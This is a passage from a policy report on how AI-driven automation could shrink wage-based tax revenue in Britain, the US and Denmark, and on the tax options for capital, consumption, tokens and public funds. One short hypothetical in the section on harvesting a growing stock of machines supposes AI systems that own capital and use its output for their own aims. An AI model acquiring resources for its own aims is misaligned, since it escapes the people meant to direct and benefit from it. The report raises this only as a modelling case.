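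Robotics is the most important omission for the question of redundancy. Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario because machines get no better at physical work. If robots could wire houses and bathe patients, the occupations that absorb displaced office workers would start losing jobs too. The economists stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

They also attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which introduces the model to a general audience, lists objections from the economists who reviewed it. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

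Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it is modelling, and some of the starting figures come from records of how people use Claude. It is hard to say which way this would bias the results, because an AI company might want its products to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators, and the scenarios range from one extreme to the other. The best safeguard is that the assumptions are public and anyone can change them in an online version.

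### How to tell displacement from redundancy

The unemployment rate alone is a poor guide to whether workers are becoming redundant. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if wages for cognitive work adjust immediately, overall unemployment in 2030 is 3.1%, lower than today. But those wages are 42% lower than they would have been without AI. A country could therefore have nearly full employment and still be in an upheaval, while 12% unemployment could be temporary if people were steadily moving into well-paid work.

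Wages outside the exposed occupations are more informative. If AI merely displaces people, wages for electricians and care workers should rise as the economy grows, perhaps after a dip while displaced workers move into those jobs. If those wages kept falling while output per person rose, the jobs would no longer be a good alternative for displaced workers. The current figures are ambiguous. Average hourly wages in the private sector rose 3.0% in the year to November 2026, while prices rose 3.7%, so real wages fell. But that average mixes exposed and unexposed jobs, and wages often lag behind prices during a burst of inflation. A fall that continued after inflation had settled would be more worrying.

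Another sign of redundancy would be that people who lose their jobs do not find new ones, even when they are willing to retrain and accept less pay. In a typical month between 2010 and 2019, about 22% of unemployed Americans found work. At that rate, 95% would have a job within a year. Researchers would need to spend several years following people who lost jobs exposed to AI, and count those who stopped looking for work, because the unemployment rate excludes them. A former call-centre worker who earns 15% less as a receptionist has been displaced. If AI then replaces her in that job and the next, she may be becoming redundant.

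The supply of new tasks matters for the same reason. According to research that Korinek and colleagues cite, the American economy created about as many new tasks for people as it automated between 1947 and 1987, and about half as many between 1987 and 2017. No data so far show that ratio heading towards zero, but a decline would appear in job advertisements long before it appeared in the labour share.

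The strongest evidence of redundancy would be machines that can build more machines without human labour. Trammell estimates that workers still receive about half of the value created in the American supply chain for computers and electronics. If that share fell steadily while output grew, the economy would be getting closer to the point where machines can multiply without workers. For now, people are still needed to build the factories and data centres behind the AI boom. American manufacturers and construction firms together added 21,000 jobs in November, while employers as a whole cut jobs.

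## What falling wages do to tax revenue

When employees' share of national income falls, as it did in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, a larger share goes to owners. Governments can then lose revenue even if nobody loses a job, because most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Most of the £70 billion in Darren Jones's warning about AI and the British state was lost tax.

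### Where three governments get their money

The US federal government collects about 49% of its revenue from individual income tax and 36% from payroll taxes on wages, according to Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank*. Investors and business owners pay some of the income tax, but about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. Federal consumption taxes bring in little, though most states have a sales tax, and corporate income tax raises only 2.8 cents per dollar of national income. Employers also save the payroll tax when they replace a person with AI, which gives them an extra reason to do it, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

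Britain collects more, from a wider range of taxes. In 2025-26, income tax came to 10.9% of GDP and National Insurance, Britain's payroll tax, to 6.8%, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). Together they provided 45% of government receipts, excluding interest and dividends. VAT provided 17% and corporation tax 8%. Workers also pay more than people with the same income from a pension. On £45,000, a retired person keeps 80p of an extra pound and a young graduate with a student loan keeps 63p, according to IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026).

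Denmark collects well over 40% of GDP in tax, about half of it from personal income tax. It has almost no social security contributions, so its benefits don't depend on a fund that workers pay into. It also has a 25% VAT on nearly everything, and revenue from it would hold up fairly well if income moved from workers to owners, as long as the owners spent the money in Denmark. But the income tax makes Denmark dependent on wages too, and corporation tax is only a minor source of revenue.

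### What the Treasury loses when a job goes

At 2025-26 rates, a British company and an employee earning £30,000 a year together pay £8,630 in income tax and National Insurance. Suppose software then does the job for almost nothing, and the whole cost of employing the worker becomes profit, which is subject to 25% corporation tax.

| Salary | Cost to the employer | Tax on the job | Corporation tax instead | Revenue lost |
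| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £30,000 | £33,750 | £8,630 | £8,440 | £190 |
| £100,000 | £114,250 | £45,690 | £28,560 | £17,130 |

The Treasury loses almost nothing on the first job, apart from any benefits the worker claims, and a great deal on the second. Progressive taxes therefore make a government especially vulnerable to AI that replaces well-paid office workers. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, finds the same for the federal government. In its simulations, taxes on higher corporate profits don't fully make up for lost taxes on labour unless corporate tax rates rise significantly.

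The loss also depends on who gets the savings. If the company pays a foreign AI supplier £20,000 a year to do the £30,000 job, only £13,750 becomes British profit, and the Treasury loses £5,190. If competition forces the company to pass that saving on to customers, it has no extra profit to tax. Customers might spend the money on something else, which would bring in some VAT, and the government would also pay less for what it buys. But government debt is fixed in cash, so it would not shrink as prices fell.

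### The most a tax on labour can raise

A government could respond by raising tax rates on the remaining wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the limit. Let s be labour's share of output, t the tax rate on wages, and ε a measure of how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. In the model, the amount of work is proportional to (1 − t)^ε and output is proportional to the amount of work raised to the power s. Wages are always a fraction s of output, so revenue is proportional to

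t × (1 − t)^(εs)

Revenue peaks when t = 1/(1 + εs). At that rate, the tax raises this fraction of output:

s/(1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, the results are:

| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises most | Most the tax can raise, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

The wage tax rate that raises the most revenue approaches 100% as labour's share of output falls, because output hardly suffers when people work less. But even at that rate, revenue falls towards zero as a share of output, because there are hardly any wages left to tax. Federal, state and local governments in the US together collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. If labour's share fell below 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much.

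Governments would be unwise to approach these limits. With labour's share at 60%, a 77% tax would reduce output by more than a third, even with the amount of capital held fixed, as the formula assumes. The formula also describes shares of output, and Korinek and Lockwood note that total wages could still rise as labour's share falls. If labour's share fell from 60% to 10% while output rose tenfold, the most a labour tax could raise would roughly double in real terms, but it would be no more than a tenth of the much larger economy.

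### The OBR's scenario

The OBR applies this reasoning to Britain's existing tax rules. In its baseline, wages and salaries stay at 40% of GDP and taxes at about 38%. In its AI scenario, the wage share halves to 20% between 2030-31 and 2075-76, profits rise by the same amount, and GDP is the same as in the baseline. The effective tax rate, meaning tax collected divided by income, is 46% on wages and 27% on profits. The government therefore loses 19p on each pound that moves from wages to profits, and the total loss is

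20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8% of GDP

Tax revenue falls from 38% of GDP to about 34%. In today's economy that drop would be more than £110 billion a year, somewhat more than corporation tax now raises.

The 46% is probably too high for this purpose. It matches what you get by dividing all income tax and National Insurance, about 18.5% of GDP, by wages. But pensioners, savers, landlords and the self-employed also pay income tax, and would still pay it if wages fell. If a fifth of that revenue came from them, the effective rate on wages would be 37%, and the loss would be only 2% of GDP.

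The OBR calls the scenario highly stylised and says the fall in wages is at the upper end of what researchers have considered. Labour's share of British GDP has stayed around 55% since the mid-1980s, despite the spread of computers and the internet. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share dips as AI spreads, then recovers to between about 40% and 67%, depending on how many new tasks people get.

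### Would growth make up the difference?

If AI made the economy 11% larger than in the baseline, a government collecting 34.2% of GDP would raise the same real revenue as in the baseline. Over 45 years, that would take only about a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth a year. The OBR estimates that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, with a range from under 0.1 to 0.8, but its projections already allow for some benefit from AI, so the extra growth would have to come on top of that. If AI added 0.8 points a year for a decade instead of 0.2, the economy would end up about 6% larger, roughly half of what is needed. If the extra 0.6 points continued until 2075-76, the economy would be about 30% larger, far more than enough.

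Public spending is the difficulty. Even without the fall in wages, the OBR expects spending other than debt interest to rise from 40% to 49% of GDP by 2075-76, mostly because of pensions and health care, while receipts stay around 41%. The table combines these projections with the AI scenario, with baseline GDP in 2075-76 set to 100.

| | GDP | Receipts | Spending | Gap, as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
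| Baseline | 100 | 41.3 | 49.0 | 7.7% |
| Wage share halves | 100 | 37.5 | 49.0 | 11.5% |
| Wage share halves, GDP 11% larger, spending fixed | 111 | 41.6 | 49.0 | 6.7% |
| Wage share halves, GDP 11% larger, spending grows with GDP | 111 | 41.6 | 54.4 | 11.5% |

Growth closes the new gap only if the government doesn't spend all the proceeds. In the Lords Economic Affairs Committee hearing *OBR* (2026), Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, said British public spending mostly rose in step with GDP in the second half of the twentieth century. Her colleague David Miles estimated that productivity would have to grow by about 2.2% a year to keep debt steady, compared with 1.4% in the baseline, and even then only if the government did not spend all the gains.

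But the costs of a welfare state depend on wages too, and the OBR's AI scenario covers only receipts. GDP roughly doubles in the OBR's baseline between 2030-31 and 2075-76, so if the wage share halved, total wages would be worth about the same in both years. The British state pension rises each year by whichever is highest out of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%. With wages barely outpacing prices, it would rise by little more than inflation. Pensions cost 9% of GDP by 2075-76 in the baseline, but Gardiner told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that they would cost only 3% or 4% if they rose with inflation alone. Much of the health budget pays staff, whose wages would presumably stagnate too. Under the present rules, then, the savings on pensions alone could exceed the 3.8% of GDP lost in tax. But pensioners would get almost none of the gains from AI, and they might vote to change those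 rules.

The same stagnation would remove a source of revenue that British governments have relied on for years. Since 2021-22 they have frozen most income tax thresholds in cash terms, so rising pay pushes people into higher tax bands. The OBR estimates that if thresholds rose only with prices until 2075-76, income tax would bring in an extra 6% of GDP, more than enough to cover the loss from the AI scenario. But that estimate assumes earnings grow 1.7 percentage points a year faster than prices. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) notes that fixed thresholds counteract the loss of tax on labour while wages are growing. If real wages were flat, thresholds that rose with prices would bring in almost nothing extra, unless a few people's pay rose a great deal while most people's fell.

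### Profits that leave the country

The OBR assumes that existing British taxes would reach all the new profits, and lists profits made offshore as a separate risk. Offshore profits could reduce revenue by more than the fall in wages does. This table applies the OBR's tax rates to different cases, including one in which wages disappear entirely, and shows the revenue losses in points of GDP.

| Wage share in 2075-76 | Britain taxes all the new profits | Half go abroad untaxed | All go abroad untaxed |
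| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 7.6 | 13.0 | 18.4 |

(British GDP would also be smaller if companies recorded the profits elsewhere, which the table ignores.)

Britain would lose more revenue if half its wages became foreign profits than if all its wages became British profits. If all wages became profits and Britain taxed all of them, the government would still collect about 30% of GDP, a larger share than American governments collect today. If all those profits went abroad, it would collect under 20%, and almost everyone would need support.

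*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues at the Windfall Trust, traces these routes for an average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The Trust also produced the estimates that Jones cited. Income can move from wages to less heavily taxed profits, to companies abroad, or to consumers through lower prices and free services. Across six scenarios, tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly unchanged to 15% lower. With the cost of supporting displaced workers included, the worst result is a 28% decline.

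These losses come much faster than the OBR's, which reach 10% of tax revenue after 45 years. If the decline were steady, a 15% loss over a whole decade could mean a loss of nearly 30% in the final year. Ieong and colleagues say the results are not predictions, and users can change the assumptions in an online simulator. The favourable end of their range is also plausible. Arun Advani, who directs a tax research centre at Warwick University, notes in the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* that AI could improve public finances if it made workers more productive instead of replacing them, because wages and consumption would both rise.

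Higher unemployment is the other large omission from the OBR's scenario. Gardiner told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee about a 2023 OBR estimate that government borrowing would fall by about £20 billion if 500,000 people who were out of work for health reasons returned to work. Two thirds would come from extra tax and one third from lower benefits. If AI put the same number of people out of work, the cost to the government would probably be less than £20 billion, because machines would keep producing what those people used to produce, and the government could tax the profit.

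### How much a tax on AI would raise now

If wages bring in less tax revenue, a government might hope that AI will bring in more. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) test this in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper that models the US economy with AI hardware as a separate kind of capital. They estimate that the hardware's quality-adjusted value grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, but it is still worth less than 5% as much as the country's buildings and other structures.

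The paper then models a higher tax on income from AI capital, with the proceeds paid equally to everyone. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of about 92%, which is possible because owners pay tax only on income after depreciation and so still recover the cost of their chips. But the tax shrinks the stock of AI capital by 63% and output by 1.8%, and it raises the payments only from 2.9% to 3.4% of an average worker's income, an increase of roughly $300 a year. If the price of AI hardware then halves, firms want more of it and the payments reach 3.7%.

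Even with AI at half the price, funding a payment of $12,000 a year requires the government to raise the consumption tax from 6.4% to 28%, a little above Denmark's VAT rate, and tax AI income at 84%. Output falls by 5.2%. Low-skilled workers gain the equivalent of a permanent 3.7% rise in consumption, while high-skilled workers lose the equivalent of 4.6% and business owners 8.2%.

The model is much more informative about the next few years than about economic redundancy. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and equipment, which makes them complements. Cheaper AI therefore raises skilled wages in the model, and the wage tax base never collapses. The AI stock also leaves out the profits of companies that sell AI services. If machines did most of the work, AI capital would be enormous and a tax on it would raise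 far more. But a government can't collect that revenue until the machines exist, and some taxpayers may lose their jobs before then.

### Ansell's proposals for Britain

Ben Ansell, a political economist at Oxford, set out a plan for the British tax system in IPPR's *Taxing times* (August 2026). The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) describes IPPR, a think tank, as close to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. To raise money soon, Ansell suggests taxing capital gains at the same rates as income, with an allowance for investment, or reversing the Conservatives' cuts to National Insurance between 2022 and 2024. He would also make high-earning pensioners pay the 2% National Insurance charge that younger workers pay on earnings above £50,270, and replace council tax and stamp duty with a yearly property tax of about 0.65%.

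A fall in wages would affect these measures very differently. Reversing the National Insurance cuts would make Britain's tax revenue more dependent on pay. Taxing capital gains like income would make it less so, because those gains would probably grow as profits did. The property tax would raise only as much as the two taxes it replaced, but its base can't move abroad and doesn't consist of wages.

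Ansell suggests three further taxes for an economy transformed by AI. The first is a progressive consumption tax, which could come with a basic income. The second is a tax on the tokens that AI models produce, which would probably need international cooperation. The third is a tax on unearned returns from AI, for use if wealth becomes extremely concentrated. Ansell (2026) recalls in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* that the proposal to charge working pensioners put him on front pages and drew angry letters, while the part about AI, which he thinks will matter far more, got little attention.

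### Strain or insolvency?

The OBR's scenario would put the British state under serious strain at present tax rates. But Britain would have 45 years to make up the lost revenue of 3.8% of GDP, and the OBR already expects tax receipts to rise by 2.2% of GDP in the five years to 2030-31. Ageing is a bigger problem, since IPPR estimates that it will put pressure on the public finances of almost 10% of GDP by 2075. Taxing the income that moved from wages to profits at 46% instead of 27% would remove the loss, if owners didn't respond by investing less or moving their profits.

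However, if the shortfall grew steadily to 3.8% of GDP and the government borrowed to cover it, debt would be higher by about 85% of GDP by 2075-76, even if interest rates were no higher than the growth rate. Britain is in a poor position to take on that much more debt. Gardiner told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that debt, now a little under 100% of GDP, would reach about 300% by the 2070s in the baseline, which assumes no fall in the wage share.

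A government could realistically become insolvent if wages fall within years instead of decades and the profits go abroad. It would lose revenue faster than it could change the tax system, and much of the income it needed to tax would be out of its reach. Ieong and colleagues warn that governments that wait for proof of mass displacement may be left with only inflation, capital controls, austerity or default. The United States is better placed than Britain to tax the profits because it is home to most of the leading AI companies, but its federal government depends more heavily on taxing pay.

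## Can the returns to capital be taxed enough?

A government that loses taxes on wages has to collect more from the owners of capital, who can respond by investing less, moving their money to another country, or putting off spending it. How much the government can raise depends on which part of their income it taxes and whether other governments tax that part too.

### Rent and the normal return

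Suppose investors won't buy a machine unless it earns at least 5% a year, the normal return. A baker's new oven would earn 5%, while a drug company with a patent earns 30% on its equipment. The 25 points above the normal return are rent. If the government takes a fifth of both returns, the drug company keeps 24% and goes on investing, but the baker would keep only 4%, so she doesn't buy the oven. For this reason Korinek and Lockwood want governments to tax rent heavily and, in today's economy, to leave the normal return alone.

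A cash-flow tax does this by letting firms deduct the whole cost of a machine in the year they buy it. If the rate is 20%, the baker saves $20 in tax when she buys the $100 oven, so she puts in only $80. If the oven and its earnings are worth $105 a year later, she pays $21 in tax and keeps $84, which is 5% more than her $80. The government has in effect bought a fifth of the oven and earned 5% on it. It earns 30% on its fifth of the drug company's equipment. But it must also bear a fifth of any losses, which is hard to arrange, since firms could invent losses to claim refunds.

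Rent is also hard to recognise. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $10.5 million. That return looks like rent, but the investor has earned only 5% on the whole $10 million. A heavy tax on the winner's gain, with no refund for the losses, would leave the investor with an overall loss and little reason to fund another ten companies.

Taxing the normal return would do more damage in an automated economy than it does now. Trammell and Patel explain that today a lower saving rate leaves a country poorer but doesn't permanently slow its growth, which comes mainly from labour-saving inventions. If machines built machines, saving would drive growth. Suppose robots multiplied by 20% a year, a tax took a quarter of that return, and owners reinvested the rest. The stock would then grow by 15% a year. After 20 years it would be 57% smaller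 than without the tax, unless the government reinvested the revenue.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes such as VAT while people still do most of the consuming. If machines later use much of what the economy produces, they propose taxing AI capital directly.

A consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth. For example, a woman with $100,000 in savings who will earn $300,000 over the rest of her life has $400,000 to spend, ignoring interest. With a 25% tax on everything she buys, that pays for goods worth $320,000 before tax. A 20% tax on her wages and a one-off 20% levy on her savings would leave her the same amount. In general, a consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages and existing wealth.

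The tax doesn't penalise saving. Someone who can earn 20% by investing for a year can still buy 20% more next year than today, because the tax takes the same fraction in both years. A 25% tax on investment returns would cut that gain to 15%.

Without wages, a consumption tax becomes a levy on existing wealth, which nobody can avoid by working or saving less. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, raising this tax and sharing the proceeds equally brings everyone's consumption closer together. In practice, people evade sales taxes or avoid them by doing things themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. When the consumption tax can go no higher, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a fallback. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all the taxes Americans pay today. Retired people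 would have reason to object, because they paid tax on their wages and would pay again when they spent their savings.

A more serious weakness of a consumption tax is that owners pay only when they spend. Someone who receives $200 million a year and spends $20 million of it, including tax, would pay $4 million under a 25% tax, or 2% of his income. He or his heirs will pay more if they ever spend the rest, so in theory the government loses nothing by waiting. But people without wages need the money now, and if investment in machines returns 20% a year, the government would probably have to pay a high rate of interest to borrow against his future spending.

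### Harvesting a growing stock of machines

Waiting to tax owners until they spend their money doesn't help if they never spend it. Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI systems that own the capital and use its output for their own aims, or a few people who already have all they want and reinvest the rest. They compare taxing such an economy to harvesting a growing tree, where the government has to decide each year how much to cut and how much to leave.

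Suppose the stock of AI capital is worth 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A yearly tax of 4% of the stock raises 4 at first and slows the stock's growth to 16% a year. Twenty years later, the same rate raises about 78.

| Yearly tax on the stock | Revenue at first | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| 11% | 11 | 26 | 62 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

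The 4% comes from economists' common assumption that people value consumption a year from now about that much less than consumption today. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals that figure, however fast the machines multiply. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the money less, and these effects cancel out. If people care more about keeping their living standards even over time, the best rate at this speed of growth is about 11%.

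The model has one representative person who lives entirely on tax revenue, and it sets no minimum for what that person needs. If feeding and housing everyone cost 10 a year, a 4% tax would raise too little for more than the first six years. A government would have to start with a higher rate, or borrow, even if this left people poorer later.

The burden of a tax on the capital stock also depends on what the capital earns. At a 20% return, a 4% tax takes a fifth of the income. If obsolescence holds returns to 3–5%, as Albrecht expects, the same tax would take at least four fifths of the income, and possibly all of it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on the corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't people. However, firms can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return that a harvesting tax needs to reach.

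### Taxing fortunes and inheritances

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, is the most efficient tax in a fully automated economy. They still prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, even though it would slow growth, because the flat tax would give everyone an income but let a shrinking group end up owning all the machines. A progressive consumption tax might not prevent this, because the rich could put off spending until a friendlier government cut the rate.

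Trammell and Patel think inheritance taxes would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. People on average care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and around half of what they leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn.

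In the earlier example, one couple's only child inherits $800,000 and the other couple's four children inherit $100,000 each. A 50% tax on anything above $200,000 would take $300,000 from the only child. Sharing that equally among all five children would leave her with $560,000 and the others with $160,000 each, so the ratio would fall from 8:1 to 3.5:1. But the tax would collect nothing from fortunes held by foundations or from owners who never die, and Mowshowitz expects that the very rich won't die. Another option, suggested by Trammell and Patel, is to require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a limit.

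Progressive taxes on capital are hard to run. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) explains that most capital taxes are flat because owners can shift assets between people and accounts, and tax offices struggle to verify who really owns the savings. Bastani and Waldenström prefer to spread ownership of capital by encouraging people to hold shares, directly or through pension funds. They also saw no need yet to move taxes from labour to capital, because labour's share of income had been fairly stable in most rich countries up to 2021. They named the United States as an exception, and its labour share has since fallen further.

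### Capital that can leave

Factories and data centres rarely move, but their owners can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all new investment to the other. In Trammell and Patel's comparison, if capital earns 5% a year and she reinvests all her returns, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes no more than one year. The shift is faster when equipment wears out quickly. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and she stops replacing them, two thirds of that capital is gone in three years.

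Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile in two other ways. Machines that need no skilled workers can run almost anywhere, including places where hardly anyone lives. New technology may also let owners put large amounts of capital in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax it.

This mobility affects who bears the tax. Suppose investors can earn 5% after tax anywhere in the world, and one small country starts taxing capital income at 20%. Investors will put money there only if machines earn 6.25% before tax, so they build fewer of them. In a standard model where capital owners receive a third of income and machines don't wear out, wages fall by about 11%. Workers lose income equal to 7% of the country's original output, the government collects 6%, and investors still earn 5%. In a fully automated economy, there would be no wages to reduce.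 Landowners would bear part of the loss, and investors could move most of their machines abroad.

A tax on rent is harder to pass on, because a company with a patent is presumably already charging the price that earns it the most. But the company can still book the profit in a country with lower taxes.

Governments can tax capital based on where its owners live instead of where the machines are. People care much more about where they live than where their capital is. According to research cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%, so a modest wealth tax would drive few of them out. But a country can't tax foreign owners this way, and many countries will import most of their AI.

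A worldwide tax would remove the reason to move capital. Bastani and Waldenström note that cooperation between tax authorities has already made it easier to tax mobile capital income. Trammell and Patel fear that automation will make agreement harder. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have small populations, so other countries can easily put pressure on them. An automated haven could keep growing by adding machines. If two countries started with equal capital stocks, and one stock grew by 20% a year while a harvesting tax slowed the other's growth to 16%, the untaxed economy would be nearly twice as large after 20 years, even if no capital had moved. It might then be strong enough to ignore sanctions, or to threaten the countries imposing them.

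International tax cooperation is already fragile. The US government has investigated countries that tax digital services, threatened tariffs against them, and ordered a new round of investigations in 2025. Canada and India have dropped their taxes, and Italy has agreed to reform its own.

### Land and natural resources

Nobody can move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets. Governments would have to separate the value of the resource from the value of what people have added to it, which isn't easy when a farmer sells a field together with its irrigation system. They would also have to avoid taxing away the reward for finding new deposits.

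The main problem with resource taxes is that they can raise only a limited amount. If a field earns its owner $100 a year and the government takes $120, nobody will want to own it, so the most the government can collect is $100. Resource taxes could therefore raise no more than the 5% or so of world income that goes to resource owners. In the earlier example, supporting half of all workers at 70% of their old wage cost 16% of output, more than three times as much. The limit would rise if land became scarce, but Trammell and Patel think this could take a long time.

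### Robots, computing power and tokens

In 2026 several American politicians proposed taxing AI itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. Proposals in Congress ranged from charges on tokens to an excise tax on the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Greg Casar's bill would spend the revenue from a token tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

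Korinek and Lockwood sort such taxes by what they fall on. A yearly charge on owning robots or computer hardware is a tax on capital and discourages investment. A charge on tokens, digital services or robot cleaning bought by households is a tax on consumption. They would exempt businesses from the consumption tax, because otherwise it would build up along the supply chain. A bakery would pay it on the AI that orders its flour, and a café that bought the bread would pay it again on the AI that does its accounts. Governments could collect it through existing VAT systems, which already refund the tax that businesses pay on their purchases.

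That exemption undermines the other reason for taxing AI, which is to slow the replacement of workers. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI agents would pay no tax on the tokens. To discourage such replacements, the tax would have to fall on businesses. Korinek and Lockwood see a case for taxing businesses this way while labour is still valuable, because it could steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but not once machines can do nearly everything.

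A charge per token has practical problems too. When the investor Mark Cuban proposed one, Dave Friedman objected that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count without changing the service. Friedman also noted that prices per token have been falling roughly 200-fold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but if that price fell to 5 cents, the charge would be twenty times the price. A percentage of the sale price avoids both problems. Dario Amodei has suggested 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, has suggested a 10% surcharge.

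Friedman and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey also warn that taxing American providers would send customers to foreign ones. Collecting the tax in the customer's location avoids much of this problem. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for surcharges on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Whatever the design, the rates now under discussion would raise little at first. For a 3% levy to raise 1% of US GDP, AI companies would need about $11 trillion in yearly sales, equal to a third of GDP.

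Bastani and Waldenström's main worry about robot taxes is classification, since a tax office would have to decide whether a self-checkout till, a spreadsheet or a self-steering tractor counts as a robot. The estimated gains are also small. In one of the studies they review, taxing equipment more heavily than buildings is worth about 0.4% of lifetime consumption. Another finds that a government could get nearly all the benefit by adjusting income tax instead. A third supports a robot tax only until the workers who can't change occupation have retired. These models assume that people still earn wages, so they provide little evidence about full automation.

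*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes taxing the value that AI adds rather than the number of machines. A ledger would estimate how much of each task's value came from people, AI, robots, data and other capital. Firms would pay more tax when machines replaced workers and less when they trained workers. The proposal has not yet been tested on a real economy. When a doctor and an AI system reach a diagnosis that neither could have reached alone, there is no single correct way to split the credit, and firms would have a strong incentive to dispute the ledger's estimate.

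### Owning the machines instead of taxing them

A public shareholder receives its dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, published by Epoch AI, use this to compare ways of sharing the income from AI. They rank them by how much control citizens get over the capital itself:

- Philanthropy gives citizens none.
- With a basic income, citizens control capital only through voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it.
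- A sovereign wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund, makes the state a shareholder.
- Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- In an extreme version, each citizen could also shut down some of the machines.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out shares (universal basic capital) or hold them itself, even though people could buy shares with a basic income. People might save too little, concentrated ownership might endanger everyone else, and a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't reach.

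Windfall clauses are voluntary commitments by AI companies to share exceptional profits. They don't discourage investment much, because ordinary profits are exempt. But they bind only the companies that sign them, and a rival that kept all its profits would have more to invest.

Alaska and Norway both built public funds from oil money. Alaska paid each resident a yearly dividend of $1,000 in 2025, while Norway uses its fund to pay for public services. Both funds show that public ownership can last for decades, but the two governments had the advantage of oil fields in their own territory that couldn't be moved abroad, and they didn't have to take shares away from anyone.

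Matching Alaska's dividend across the United States would cost about $340 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would have to be worth about $8.5 trillion to cover that. To cover benefits costing 16% of GDP, it would have to be worth four times annual GDP. A government would need decades, or very high returns, to build such a fund from ordinary tax revenue.

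Bernie Sanders proposed a quicker way in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time tax of half the largest AI companies' shares and hold them in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs. From a company worth $1.5 trillion, the fund would get $750 billion of stock. If it paid out 4% a year, that would be $30 billion, or under $90 per American.

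In theory, a levy on existing wealth is ideal, because investors can't undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless consider it impractical. After a 50% levy, investors in the next industry would expect another and invest less. A fund that bought shares at market prices would avoid this problem, though it would get no discount. Korinek and Lockwood favour such purchases as insurance. If AI stalls, the fund earns modest returns, but if AI takes over much of the economy, the shares gain value just as revenue from wage taxes falls. The fund would have to keep buying, because owning half of today's leading companies would give it no claim on their replacements.

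### A simulated economy that imports its AI

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, tested several of these taxes in a simulation published in June 2026 as *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. It models 2,000 households, along with firms, a government and the rest of the world, over 600 periods. Every payment by one party is a receipt for another.

The main experiments describe a country like Britain. Robots and AI computing power earn competitive returns, which automation drives down. The foreign company that owns the AI models charges a licence fee well above its costs. Wossnig sets this fee at a quarter of the value added in work that AI can do, or about 13% of the country's output. Firms can deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so corporation tax collects almost none of it. The table gives the results once the economy has settled.

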